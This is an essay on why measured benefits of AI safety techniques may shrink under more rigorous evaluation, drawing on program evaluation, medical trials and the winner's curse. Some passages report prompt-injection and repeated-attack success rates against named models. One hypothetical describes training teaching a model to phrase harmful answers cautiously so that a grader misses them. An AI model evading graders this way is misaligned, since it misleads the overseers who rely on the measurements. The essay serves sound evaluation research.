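# Why AI safety interventions may look weaker as their evaluations become more rigorous

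## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Program evaluation is the branch of social science that measures whether programs such as job training or prison counseling help the people they serve. Evaluators have suspected for about half a century that more rigorous studies tend to find smaller benefits, or none. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse dangerous requests or to stop deceiving users, and they report how much each technique reduces the bad behavior. Whether those reductions also shrink as the tests improve is an empirical question, and answering it requires a more precise claim than the one social scientists started with.

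### Rossi's laws

The best-known version of the suspicion comes from the sociologist Peter Rossi. Under the Iron Law he proposed in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (Rossi, 1987), "the expected value of any net impact assessment" of a large social program is zero. Net impact is the change in an outcome beyond what would have happened anyway, so an evaluator who knows nothing else about a program should expect to find no effect. Under his Stainless Steel Law, the better a study's design, the more likely it is to estimate zero net impact. Rossi therefore expected zero more often from randomized experiments, in which chance decides who enters the program, than from less rigorous methods.

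Rossi thought the Stainless Steel Law was the sturdier of the two because of how clients enter programs. People who sign up may already be recovering, and administrators may pick clients who are. Comparing clients with everyone else then makes the program look responsible for improvements that would have happened anyway. Random assignment removes this error by spreading such people evenly over both groups.

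This argument predicts that a better design will lower the estimate only where the bias favors the program. If a clinic takes the hardest cases, a naive comparison understates its benefit, and a better design should raise the estimate. Good design moves an estimate toward the true effect on average, and that effect is zero only for programs that do not work. The Stainless Steel Law therefore depends in part on the Iron Law.

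Even in 1987 Rossi defended the laws only as statistical regularities. He called the Iron Law "somewhat spongy" and listed exceptions, including old-age pensions, federally subsidized family planning clinics and psychotherapy. In a footnote he also restricted the Iron Law to large programs, mainly those run by established government agencies, and excluded small demonstrations and programs run by their own designers. The second exclusion matters for AI because the company that invents a safety technique often also applies and tests it.

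By 2003 the paper embarrassed Rossi. In *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered* (Rossi, 2003), he told a conference of policy researchers that the laws appeared to rest on data but came only from the strong impression he had formed by reading a great many evaluations. He no longer thought anyone could take either law seriously as originally stated, because quite a large number of well-conducted evaluations had by then found effects big enough to matter. He still believed that the majority found no effect or a marginal one, though he had no firm numbers for this either. He also complained that small, poorly funded groups carried out most evaluations, with designs too weak to support a conclusion in either direction.

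Later evaluators have mostly kept the impression but no longer treat it as a law. *Program Evaluation's Path to Greater Policy Relevance* treats Rossi's rules as a humorous overstatement. Brown (2020), a veteran evaluator of health programs, says in the lecture *The Evolving Art of Program Evaluation* that the essence of the Iron Law survives. Straight Talk on Evidence, a team at the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, cites 90 educational interventions that a US federal institute tested in randomized trials, and close to 90 percent of them showed weak or no positive effects. Such counts are evidence about the Iron Law, but they cannot test the Stainless Steel Law because every study in them has a strong design. Testing that law requires comparing weak and strong studies of the same kind of intervention.

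### Interventions, counterfactuals and estimands

An intervention is a change that someone makes to a system or program to improve an outcome. In refusal training, for example, developers train a language model to decline harmful requests. The effect of an intervention is the difference between the outcome with it and the counterfactual, which is what the outcome would have been without it. The same jobseeker cannot both take a course and skip it, so evaluators of social programs have to estimate the counterfactual from other people's outcomes.

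Evaluation is often easier for AI developers, who can keep a copy of the model from before the training and give both versions the same prompts. This simple design rules out the self-selection behind Rossi's Stainless Steel Law. If measured safety effects still shrink under better testing, something else must be responsible. The grader, meaning the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a failure, may have been lenient toward the trained model, or the test prompts may have resembled the training examples too closely.

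An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to measure. The term is standard in drug trials, where the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) calls on researchers to specify the estimand before the trial begins. This matters because some patients stop taking the drug and others add a second one, and "the effect of the drug" means different things depending on how the researchers account for those patients.

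*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark, or standard test, and its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The two estimates can be nearly equal, but the second is more uncertain because it depends on which questions happened to be included in the test. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in accuracy on the wider set. A reader could wrongly conclude that the difference had disappeared, when the comparison had only been extended to a broader set of questions. The same can happen when comparing one model before and after safety training.

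Estimands multiply once an AI system acts over many steps. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, studied AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, and asked what a reviewer gains by checking a proposed action before it goes through. Take an agent that handles customer orders and proposes to cancel one. The researchers define three different effects of review:

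- the effect of reviewing this cancellation when a coin flip decides each later review;
- the effect of reviewing this cancellation when no later review follows;
- the gain from reviewing every cancellation throughout the task, compared with reviewing nothing at all.

The effects of single reviews do not necessarily add up to the gain from the full policy, because each review can change what the agent does next and therefore which decisions come up later. All three quantities can reasonably be called "the effect of review", so two careful teams could publish different numbers without either making a mistake.

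Sawarni and colleagues also found heterogeneity, which is real variation in an effect across people, models, prompts or settings. Review raised the estimated success rate for several kinds of order handling, and in a second test environment its effect varied across agents. When an effect varies a lot, a follow-up study can report a smaller average simply because it sampled more cases where the intervention does little.

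Finally, fidelity is how closely the delivered intervention matches its design. If a company tests a model with a content filter on but then turns the filter off for half its customers, the average benefit across all customers drops by about half, even though the filter still works as well where it is on. Rossi named faulty delivery as one of three sources of program failure, along with misreading the problem and choosing the wrong remedy.

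### Three meanings of rigor

"More rigorous" is as ambiguous as "the effect". *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six facets of rigor, from the background knowledge behind a project to the inferences at its end. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides rigor into conceptual, epistemic and operational kinds. Both schemes cover research as a whole. Olteanu and colleagues also observe that AI researchers tend to call work rigorous either when its statistics are correct or when its benchmarks are large or complex. This observation is especially useful for the narrower question of why an effect size changes between two tests, because these qualities are separate and change the effect for different reasons.

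For Rossi, rigor meant ruling out other explanations. An AI test therefore needs the same prompts with and without the intervention, a grader who does not know which version produced which answer, and enough prompts that chance cannot easily explain the result. If the estimand stays the same while the design improves, and the estimate falls by more than chance would explain, the earlier estimate was too high.

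Security researchers more often use "rigor" to mean how hard a test tries to break a defense. They may bring in an adaptive attacker, a tester who knows the defense and changes approach in response to it. A defense that stops nearly every crude attack may stop few adaptive ones. The success rate against crude attacks can still be accurate, but it is misleading when a developer quotes it as if it covered adaptive attacks too.

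An evaluation can also become more rigorous by more closely resembling real use. A study can follow actual users of a finished product for months, including their odd requests and configurations. This also changes the estimand, in a direction that is hard to guess, because most users never attack a model but may accidentally trigger failures that no tester thought of.

A study can do well on one of these and poorly on another. Brown notes that a good randomized trial gives unbiased estimates for the people in it, but because participants must consent, it is doubtful that the results extend to anyone else. Similarly, an AI laboratory can run a sound comparison on prompts that no user would write.

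### One result, several effect sizes

An effect size is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome. It can be stated in percentage points, as a ratio or in standard deviations, and the choice among these can determine whether a benefit seems to shrink.

In an invented case, refusal training cuts the share of harmful answers from 40% to 4%. The difference is 36 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 36/40, or 90%. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the odds of a harmful answer fall from 0.40/0.60, about 0.67, to 0.04/0.96, about 0.042. The odds ratio is 0.042/0.67, or about one sixteenth. A developer could truthfully report the same result as a drop of 36 points, a 90% reduction or a sixteenfold cut in the odds.

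The last of these, the odds ratio, can be misread as a ratio of probabilities. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) warn in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, that people who make this mistake overestimate the effect, especially when the event is common. In the invented case, they would divide 40% by sixteen and expect 2.5% harmful answers instead of 4%. The effect looks smaller when the same data are reported as safe answers, which rise from 60% to 96%, a relative increase of only 60%.

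Experiments in medicine suggest that the wording of a result sways even experts. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 94% of doctors agreed that a drug was effective after seeing its benefit as a relative reduction in deaths, but only 68% agreed after seeing the same benefit as 2 percentage points. In the paper's own experiment on the BBC News website, readers who saw only a relative figure had to guess the underlying risks. Their median guess for the higher risk was 17 in 100, close to the true figure of 19, but individual guesses varied widely, with a median absolute error of 11 points.

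Shrinkage is hard to judge when the starting rate changes between tests. The table adds two more invented tests of the same refusal training, one with stronger attacks and one with ordinary users' prompts.

| Test | Harmful answers without training | Harmful answers with training | Difference in points | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 40% | 4% | 36 | 90% | 0.06 |
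| Stronger attacks | 90% | 54% | 36 | 40% | 0.13 |
| Ordinary users' prompts | 4% | 0.4% | 3.6 | 90% | 0.10 |

Under stronger attacks, the benefit in percentage points is unchanged, but the relative reduction falls by more than half. Among ordinary users, the relative reduction holds, while the benefit in percentage points falls to a tenth of its earlier value. Someone arguing for or against shrinkage could choose whichever measure supported their case. Reporting both underlying rates removes most of the temptation to do so.

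Social scientists often use "effect size" to mean the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. Higgins and colleagues note that later trials closer to everyday practice may admit a wider range of participants, which increases the standard deviation. The same raw benefit then gives a smaller effect size.

### What would count as evidence in AI safety

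Applied to AI, the claim should be that the measured effect of a safety intervention tends to shrink, though not necessarily to zero, as a specified kind of rigor increases. The best evidence would be pairs of tests of the same intervention on the same model, where the second test is more rigorous in only one way and both tests measure failure rates with and without the intervention. The effect would have to shrink in most pairs. Researchers would also have to choose the pairs without regard to how impressive the first result was. Otherwise the winner's curse, the tendency of results selected for being large to overstate the true effect, would produce declines by itself.

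Effects that hold or grow under stricter testing count against the claim. An effect may grow, for example, because a more accurate grader detects many harmful answers from the untreated model that earlier grading missed, which makes the training look more effective. If effects grew about as often as they shrank, the claim would fail as a generalization, even if some highly regarded techniques had lost most of their measured effect.

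Several kinds of findings seem relevant to the claim but are weak evidence for it. A report that attackers broke a defended model in 54% of attempts does not measure the defense's effect unless someone also runs the same attacks on the undefended model. A small study that finds no statistically significant benefit does not show that the benefit has disappeared. Brown argues that evaluators of social programs have dismissed useful interventions because their samples were too small. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that safety metrics can improve while the properties they are meant to measure remain uncertain. This is a reason to expect measured benefits to shrink somewhat under more rigorous evaluation, but it does not show that they have.

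Agreement among benchmarks can also be weaker evidence than it appears. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and warn that such benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. Improvement on five overlapping benchmarks may therefore be closer to one result than to five, and failure on all five would be equally poor evidence that an intervention's benefit had disappeared.

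## Statistical reasons why a measured benefit shrinks or grows

Two tests of the same intervention can give different estimates of its benefit. A better study will measure a smaller benefit if some mechanism inflated the first estimate, or a larger one if some mechanism hid part of the benefit. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how large a change to expect from each mechanism.

### Who receives the intervention

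A formula captures the self-selection that Rossi blamed for inflated estimates:

measured difference = effect on those who joined + (counterfactual outcome of those who joined − outcome of those who stayed out)

The term in brackets is selection bias. Random assignment makes it zero on average.

Suppose an AI company offers an optional content filter, and the customers who switch it on are mostly cautious ones whose users rarely ask for anything harmful. These customers have a failure rate of 1% with the filter and would have a rate of 2% without it. Customers who leave it off have a failure rate of 5%. A comparison of the two groups shows a benefit of 4 percentage points, but the filter accounts for only 1 of them.

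Suppose instead that the customers with the most dangerous traffic switch on the filter. It cuts their failures from 8% to 4%, while everyone else has a rate of 3%. The same comparison makes the filter appear to raise failures by 1 point, although it halves them for the customers who use it. A randomized trial would shrink the first estimate to 1 point and turn the second into a benefit of 4 points. In AI, this bias matters mainly for evidence from deployed products.

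### The winner's curse

A fair experiment can also mislead if readers hear about it only because its result was large. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, show how to calculate the resulting inflation. Call the true effect D and the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, s. By the usual convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Power is the probability that a study reaches that threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution,

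power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s) + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring sign, divided by D.

Suppose refusal training cuts the true failure rate from 10% to 7%. A laboratory tests the untrained model on 200 prompts and the trained model on another 200. The standard error of the difference is

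s = √(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.07 × 0.93/200) = √0.0007755 ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points.

An estimate therefore has to exceed 1.96 × 2.785, about 5.5 points, in either direction to be significant. D/s is 3/2.785, or 1.08, so the power is 1 − Φ(0.88) + Φ(−3.04), about 19%. Since the true effect is only 3 points, any significant estimate in this study is an overestimate, except for the rare one in the wrong direction.

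The average of the estimates above the threshold is D + s × φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), where φ is the height of the normal curve and a is the distance from the true effect to the threshold in standard errors, 0.88. This gives 3 + 2.785 × 0.270/0.189, or about 7.0 points, an exaggeration ratio of 2.3. The other 81% of such studies average about 2.1 points. All of them together average 3, so the results are biased only when someone discards the insignificant ones. A much larger repeat of a significant study would find about 3 points on average, and readers could easily conclude that its rigor had removed more than half of the benefit.

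With about 1,350 prompts per arm, power would reach 80% and the exaggeration ratio would fall to 1.12, so significant estimates would average 3.4 points. A laboratory that believed the 7-point result would calculate that about 190 prompts per arm give 80% power, but a follow-up of that size would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the true effect. *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated* (Ioannidis, 2008) describes the same problem in genetics, where replications planned around inflated discoveries can miss real effects. Low power is also common in language research. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes a power calculator because an earlier study found standard test sets too small for many of the effects that papers report as significant.

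Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% of other parents' first-borns. The 8-point difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on births suggested a true difference well below 1 point. Even if the true difference were a full point, significant estimates from a survey of that size would be eight times too large on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

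Ioannidis stresses that this inflation occurs only when there is a threshold for claiming success and the study has too little power. When he simulated a true odds ratio of 1.25, the median odds ratio among significant results was 1.29 with 1,000 people per group, 1.60 with 250 and 2.73 with 50.

The calculation requires a value of D from outside the study, so the exaggeration ratio for a particular study is only as reliable as the guess about D. If refusal training had really cut failures by 7 points, the 200-prompt study would have had power of about 80% and its result would need little correction. Gelman (2016) has written that he would not typically use these tools himself, because he prefers not to summarize results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025) found this surprising, since the paper urges researchers to make the calculations both before and after collecting data. The formulas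 hold regardless of Gelman's preference.

The example also assumes separate prompts for each arm. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question, which removes the noise from some prompts being harder than others. In the extreme case where every prompt that defeats the trained model also defeats the untrained one, the standard error falls to 1.2 points and power rises above 50%. Five paraphrases of one prompt carry less information than five unrelated prompts, so analysts who treat the paraphrases as independent report too small a standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%.

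### Selective reporting

Journals and companies do not need to suppress every disappointing result to distort the record. Suppose many laboratories run the 200-prompt study and publish all the significant results but only a share w of the others. The published average is then

(0.19 × 7.0 + w × 0.81 × 2.1) / (0.19 + 0.81w)

If w is one fifth, this comes to 4.7 points. A reviewer who averaged every published study would still overstate the benefit by more than half.

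Selection can also happen within a single study. Ioannidis analyzed one simulated dataset of 250 participants in several defensible ways, varying the statistical adjustments, the exclusions and the treatment of five ambiguous cases. The odds ratio ranged from 1.48 to 2.88. He points out that such flexibility does no harm if researchers report every version, but becomes a problem when they prefer the most impressive one. An AI developer has similar choices, such as whether to count a partial refusal as safe or whether to drop garbled answers.

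The choice of benchmark can also make a measured benefit shrink or grow. A useless intervention has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favor on any one benchmark, so across 20 independent benchmarks the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. Overlap between benchmarks lowers that figure. The *evalci* library corrects for every comparison made, including those a user might prefer not to report.

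### Tuning an intervention on its own test

Developers usually try several versions of an intervention and keep the best. If they report its score on the same test they used to choose it, that score is partly luck. Suppose ten versions of refusal training all have a true failure rate of 7%, and each is tested on a separate set of 200 prompts. The standard error of each score is √(0.07 × 0.93/200), or 1.8 points. The best of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors from the mean, so the winning version will appear to fail only about 4.2% of the time on average. On new prompts, its failure rate will return to about 7%. If all ten versions are tested on the same prompts, their errors are correlated and the gap is smaller.

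Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured this effect on 14 public benchmarks of AI ability in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). They repeatedly split each benchmark's tasks at random, picked the top model on one half and scored it again on the other. The gap between the two scores averaged 2.38 points across the benchmarks, and a correction for selection luck cut it to 0.73. The error should be smaller on a full benchmark, which has twice as many tasks as each half. They estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 points too high. The top score on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

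Active tuning leads to similar errors. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, used automated search to find better prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. On the questions used to pick it, the best candidate prompt scored an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method, partly because the reference averages over several candidates. One model scored 19.6% on mathematics without tuning and had a reference value of 19.3% after tuning. The reported score for its best prompt was 21.4%, so a slight loss looked like a gain.

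Those inflations are modest, but one of them could account for most of a safety technique's apparent benefit if that benefit is only 3 points. Neither paper measured safety interventions. Training on the test prompts could inflate results much more, because the model can learn features specific to those prompts. A test held out from both the design and the training of the intervention removes both problems if the developer uses it only once.

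### Repeated attempts

A benefit can also shrink when both studies are unbiased. Suppose a defense cuts an attacker's chance of success per attempt from 10% to 1%, a 90% reduction. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts | Undefended | Defended | Difference in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
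| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 56 | 85% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 37 | 37% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 0 | nearly 0% |

The defense works equally well in every row, since the attacker needs an average of 10 attempts without it and 100 with it, however many attempts the test allows. The reduction is 37% in a test that allows 100 attempts because that test has a different estimand from a test that allows one. The difference in percentage points rises before it falls, so a report that gave only that figure could describe the move from 1 attempt to 100 as a fourfold increase in benefit.

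This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. At the other extreme, an attack might always succeed on 1% of harmful requests and never on the rest. The average success rate would then be 1% whether the attacker made one attempt per request or 100. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found that real attacks fall in between. The formula described individual prompts well, but the average over prompts rose more slowly because some prompts had very low success rates.

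Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If its parameters are α and β, the average chance that all N attempts fail is

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average success rate per attempt is 1%, but most prompts are far safer than that. The chance of success within 100 attempts is then 22% instead of 63%. If the undefended model's rates also vary, with α = 1 and β = 9, its average is 10% per attempt and 92% over 100. The relative reduction falls from 90% to only 76%.

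Variation between prompts can change which attack looks more dangerous. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, the attack that was weaker on a single attempt was the stronger of the two by the fifteenth. Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker, since an adaptive attacker learns from each failure.

Published figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, show success rising more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within 10 and 99% within 100.

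A relative benefit can also persist when the measure changes from one attempt to several. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates of 0.5% on one attempt and 5.5% within 15 for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 0.2% and 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5. The reduction is about 60% on one attempt and 64% within 15. While k × p is small, the chance of at least one success is close to k × p, so extra attempts multiply both rates by about the same number. The relative reduction collapses only when the undefended rate nears 100%.

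### Measurement error that hides effects

Better measurement can raise an estimate. Suppose a study scores harmfulness on a scale and reports the effect in standard deviations. Random grading noise leaves the average difference alone but widens the spread, so

measured effect = true effect × √r

where r is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between answers. If r is 0.64, a true effect of 0.50 standard deviations appears as 0.40, and a less noisy grader would recover the missing fifth.

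Yes-or-no grading has a similar problem. Let q1 be the share of real failures that a grader catches, and q0 the share of acceptable answers that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation between the true failure rate θ and the measured rate p:

p = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0)

If the grader's error rates are the same with and without the intervention, subtracting one measured rate from the other cancels the last term. The measured benefit in points is then the true benefit multiplied by (q0 + q1 − 1).

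A grader that catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers multiplies the true difference in failure rates by 0.55. If the true rates are 10% for the untrained model and 7% for the trained one, the measured rates are 10.5% and 8.85%, so a 3-point benefit appears as 1.65 points. The measured rate for the untrained model is close to the true rate, so a spot check of that rate alone would not reveal the problem.

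The winner's curse still applies when the grader hides part of the effect, which Ioannidis calls the inflation of a deflated effect. With 200 prompts per arm, this grader reduces power from 19% to about 9%, but the few estimates that reach significance still average about 7 points.

A grader's error rates can also differ between the two arms, which can bias the measured benefit in either direction. Suppose training leaves the true failure rate at 10% but teaches the model to phrase harmful answers cautiously. If the grader catches 90% of the untrained model's failures and 60% of the trained model's, the measured failure rates will be 9% and 6%, showing a 3-point benefit that does not exist. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating an AI grader's error rates from a sample of answers that people have also labeled, then solving the relation above for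 θ. For a before-and-after comparison, that sample should include answers from both versions of the model.

Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard error but doesn't change the expected estimate. If large studies of an intervention still find a smaller benefit than small ones, one likely reason is that the small studies got attention only because they overestimated the benefit by chance. Ioannidis found that, among 256 statistically significant meta-analyses of medical treatments, those with more participants showed smaller effects. He notes that this could also happen without bias, because researchers who expect a large effect may plan a small trial.

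### Splitting a drop into four parts

Any drop between two studies can be divided into four parts. Let T(q, d) be the true effect for question q under delivery d. Let B be each study's bias and C its chance error, and let the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the first and second studies. Then

first estimate − second estimate = (B₁ − B₂) + [T(q₁, d₁) − T(q₂, d₁)] + [T(q₂, d₁) − T(q₂, d₂)] + (C₁ − C₂)

The four terms are the bias removed, the change in question, the change in delivery, and chance. Any of them can be negative. If a poor grader missed part of the benefit in the first study, B₁ is negative and removing the bias raises the estimate. The winner's curse arises from chance, but selection gives it a predictable direction, so its expected size counts as bias.

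Suppose a content filter prevents failures on 20 of every 100 prompts in its developer's test but only 6 of every 100 in a later study of customers. The drop is 14 points. Researchers could trace it in steps:

- They regrade the original answers without knowing which version produced them, and the benefit falls to 16 points. Bias accounts for 4.
- They run the filter on prompts from real customers, and the benefit falls to 9. The change of question accounts for 7.
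- They find that the filter was switched on for only two thirds of customer traffic, which reduces 9 to 6. Delivery accounts for 3.

Chance affects all of these figures. If the 20-point and 6-point estimates each have a standard error of 2 points and come from separate samples, their difference has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. Chance alone could easily produce a drop of 5 points but is very unlikely to produce one of 14. Comparing two such estimates would leave the 3-point loss from delivery uncertain, but the company's records of when the filter was running provide separate evidence for it.

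AI developers can carry out these intermediate steps more easily than most social scientists, provided they have kept the old model, prompts and answers. How much of the change is attributed to the question and how much to delivery can still depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a filter is off for a third of real traffic, and that third contains most of the dangerous requests. The outage then removes far more than a third of the filter's benefit on real traffic, whereas switching the filter off for a random third of the developer's test prompts would remove about a third of the benefit measured on the test.

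## Comparisons of weak and strong study designs in social programs and medicine

Researchers can find out how much study design matters by measuring one program's effect twice, once with a randomized experiment and once without. This holds the program and its clients constant, but it covers only one program at a time. Researchers can also collect many studies of differing quality and check whether the better ones report smaller effects. This covers many more programs, but researchers may mistake a difference between programs for a difference between designs.

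### One program measured twice

The best-known program to be evaluated with both weak and strong designs is National Supported Work, a US program of the mid-1970s for people with very poor job prospects. It provided counseling and 9 to 18 months of paid work in small crews. Its clients were former drug addicts, former offenders, high school dropouts, and women who had spent most of the previous three years on welfare. Administrators in ten places randomly assigned qualified applicants to the program or to a control group. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) analyzed 1,185 women and 722 men from this experiment and found that the program raised later earnings by $851 a year for women and $886 for men, in 1982 dollars.

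LaLonde then set the control group aside and estimated the effect as an economist would have without an experiment. He drew comparison groups from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics and the Current Population Survey, and adjusted for recorded differences such as age, schooling, race and earlier earnings.

| Estimated effect on yearly earnings | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | +$851 | +$886 |
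| Panel Study group, unadjusted | −$3,357 | −$15,578 |
| Population Survey group, unadjusted | −$3,363 | −$8,870 |
| Panel Study group, adjusted | +$2,097 | −$1,228 |
| Population Survey group, adjusted | +$1,041 | −$805 |

The unadjusted comparisons made the program look very harmful because the people in the surveys already earned far more than the trainees. In 1975 the men in the Panel Study group averaged $19,056, while the male trainees averaged $3,066. Adjustment removed most of this gap, but the estimates still tended to be too high for women and too low for men. For men, the stronger design showed a gain where the weaker comparisons had shown a loss, the reverse of what Rossi's Stainless Steel Law predicts.

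Economists of the time tried to catch bad comparisons by checking whether the two groups had earned the same before training. LaLonde showed that a comparison could pass this check and still give a wrong estimate. One of his smaller comparison groups consisted of women from the Panel Study who had received welfare in 1975 and were out of work in 1976. Their earnings before the program were within $100 of the trainees' earnings, and they were similar in most other recorded respects. The estimate from this group was about $3,000, roughly 3.5 times the experimental one.

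The experimental benchmark is imprecise. Its standard error for men is $476, which gives a 95% interval from about −$50 to $1,800. Several of the estimates LaLonde rejected lie far outside that range, but the experiment alone leaves some doubt about whether the men gained at all.

Economists have argued about these data ever since. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalyzed the men's data using propensity scores, which estimate each person's probability of joining the program from their recorded characteristics. They compared trainees only with survey members who had similar scores, and their results came close to the experimental benchmark. Imbens and Xu (2024) reviewed four decades of this work in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* and found that modern methods mostly agree with one another once the comparison group is limited to people who resemble the trainees.

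However, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Imbens and Xu also ran placebo tests, in which they estimated the program's "effect" on earnings from before it began. The true effect is zero, but the methods generally produced nonzero estimates, which suggests that trainees and their matches still differed in some way that nobody had recorded. Imbens and Xu conclude that such methods can sometimes reproduce an experiment's results, and that researchers now have better tools for judging when they can.

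Their review also compares two randomized estimates from the same experiment. Dehejia and Wahba needed 1974 earnings, so they kept only the men with that data. The estimate for this subsample was $1,794, more than twice LaLonde's $886. Men were randomly assigned to the program in both samples, so self-selection cannot explain the difference. Imbens and Xu suggest that it may arise because the men in the subsample had been poorer and more often unemployed. Two sound analyses of one experiment can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of two because they cover different people.

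A workplace wellness program attracted relatively healthy people, whereas job training attracted people with unusually poor prospects. Jones, Molitor and Reif designed the program for University of Illinois employees and described it in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2019). It offered a yearly health screening, an online questionnaire about health risks, and activities such as classes on managing chronic disease, with paid time off and cash rewards. Of 12,459 employees invited, 4,834 joined the study. The researchers randomly chose 3,300 of them to be offered the program and kept the other 1,534 as a control group. In the first year, 56% of those offered the program completed the screening and questionnaire.

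Jones and colleagues first compared participants with nonparticipants, as most earlier studies had done. After adjustment for many characteristics, participants' medical spending was $104 a month lower. For the experimental estimate, they compared everyone who had received an offer with the control group, then scaled up the difference because only some of those who received an offer had taken part. This gave an increase of $52 a month with a standard error of $59, so the experiment detected no effect on spending. The apparent saving in the first comparison arose because future participants had already been spending $115 a month less than the others in the 13 months before the study.

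The observational figure has a standard error of $62, so the contrast in spending is fairly imprecise. The contrast is clearer for entry into a local running event. Participants were 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter than similar nonparticipants, whereas the experimental estimate was −1.1 points with a standard error of 1.1. The experiment found only two significant effects across 42 outcomes in the first year. Employees who received an offer were more likely to report ever having had a health screening and to believe that management cared about their health and safety.

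The study's 95% confidence intervals exclude 94 of 112 previous estimates of wellness programs' effects on medical spending and absence from work. They also exclude 21 of the 22 estimates that came from randomized trials, so the lack of randomization in most of the earlier research cannot explain all of the disagreement. Jones and colleagues suspect publication bias. They estimate that studies without a significant result were about a third as likely to be published as studies reporting significant savings. The true effects may also have differed across programs and workplaces.

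### Many studies of differing quality

One of the largest comparisons of this kind, *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016), covers 645 studies from 12 reviews of preschool, reading, mathematics and science programs. Effects were about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, on tests made by the researchers as on independent tests, and in published articles as in unpublished reports. Quasi-experiments, which compare similar groups without assigning anyone at random, found significantly larger effects than randomized experiments. Each of these differences remained in regressions that controlled for the others.

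The gap between kinds of test is the hardest to interpret. A researcher-made test often covers exactly the skills that the program practiced, which pupils in the control group may never have encountered. If a program teaches fractions in an unusual notation and then tests pupils in that notation, the gain is real but is weak evidence of improvement in mathematics generally. Part of the gap therefore arises because the two kinds of test measure different things. An AI developer that writes the benchmark for its own safety technique is in much the same position as these researchers.

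Researchers commonly call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft (2020) points out that these thresholds are based on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments from the 1960s, mostly on undergraduates. Well-designed field experiments in education often find effects that are small by this standard, or no effect. Applying the convention to a large school trial means comparing it with a very different kind of study.

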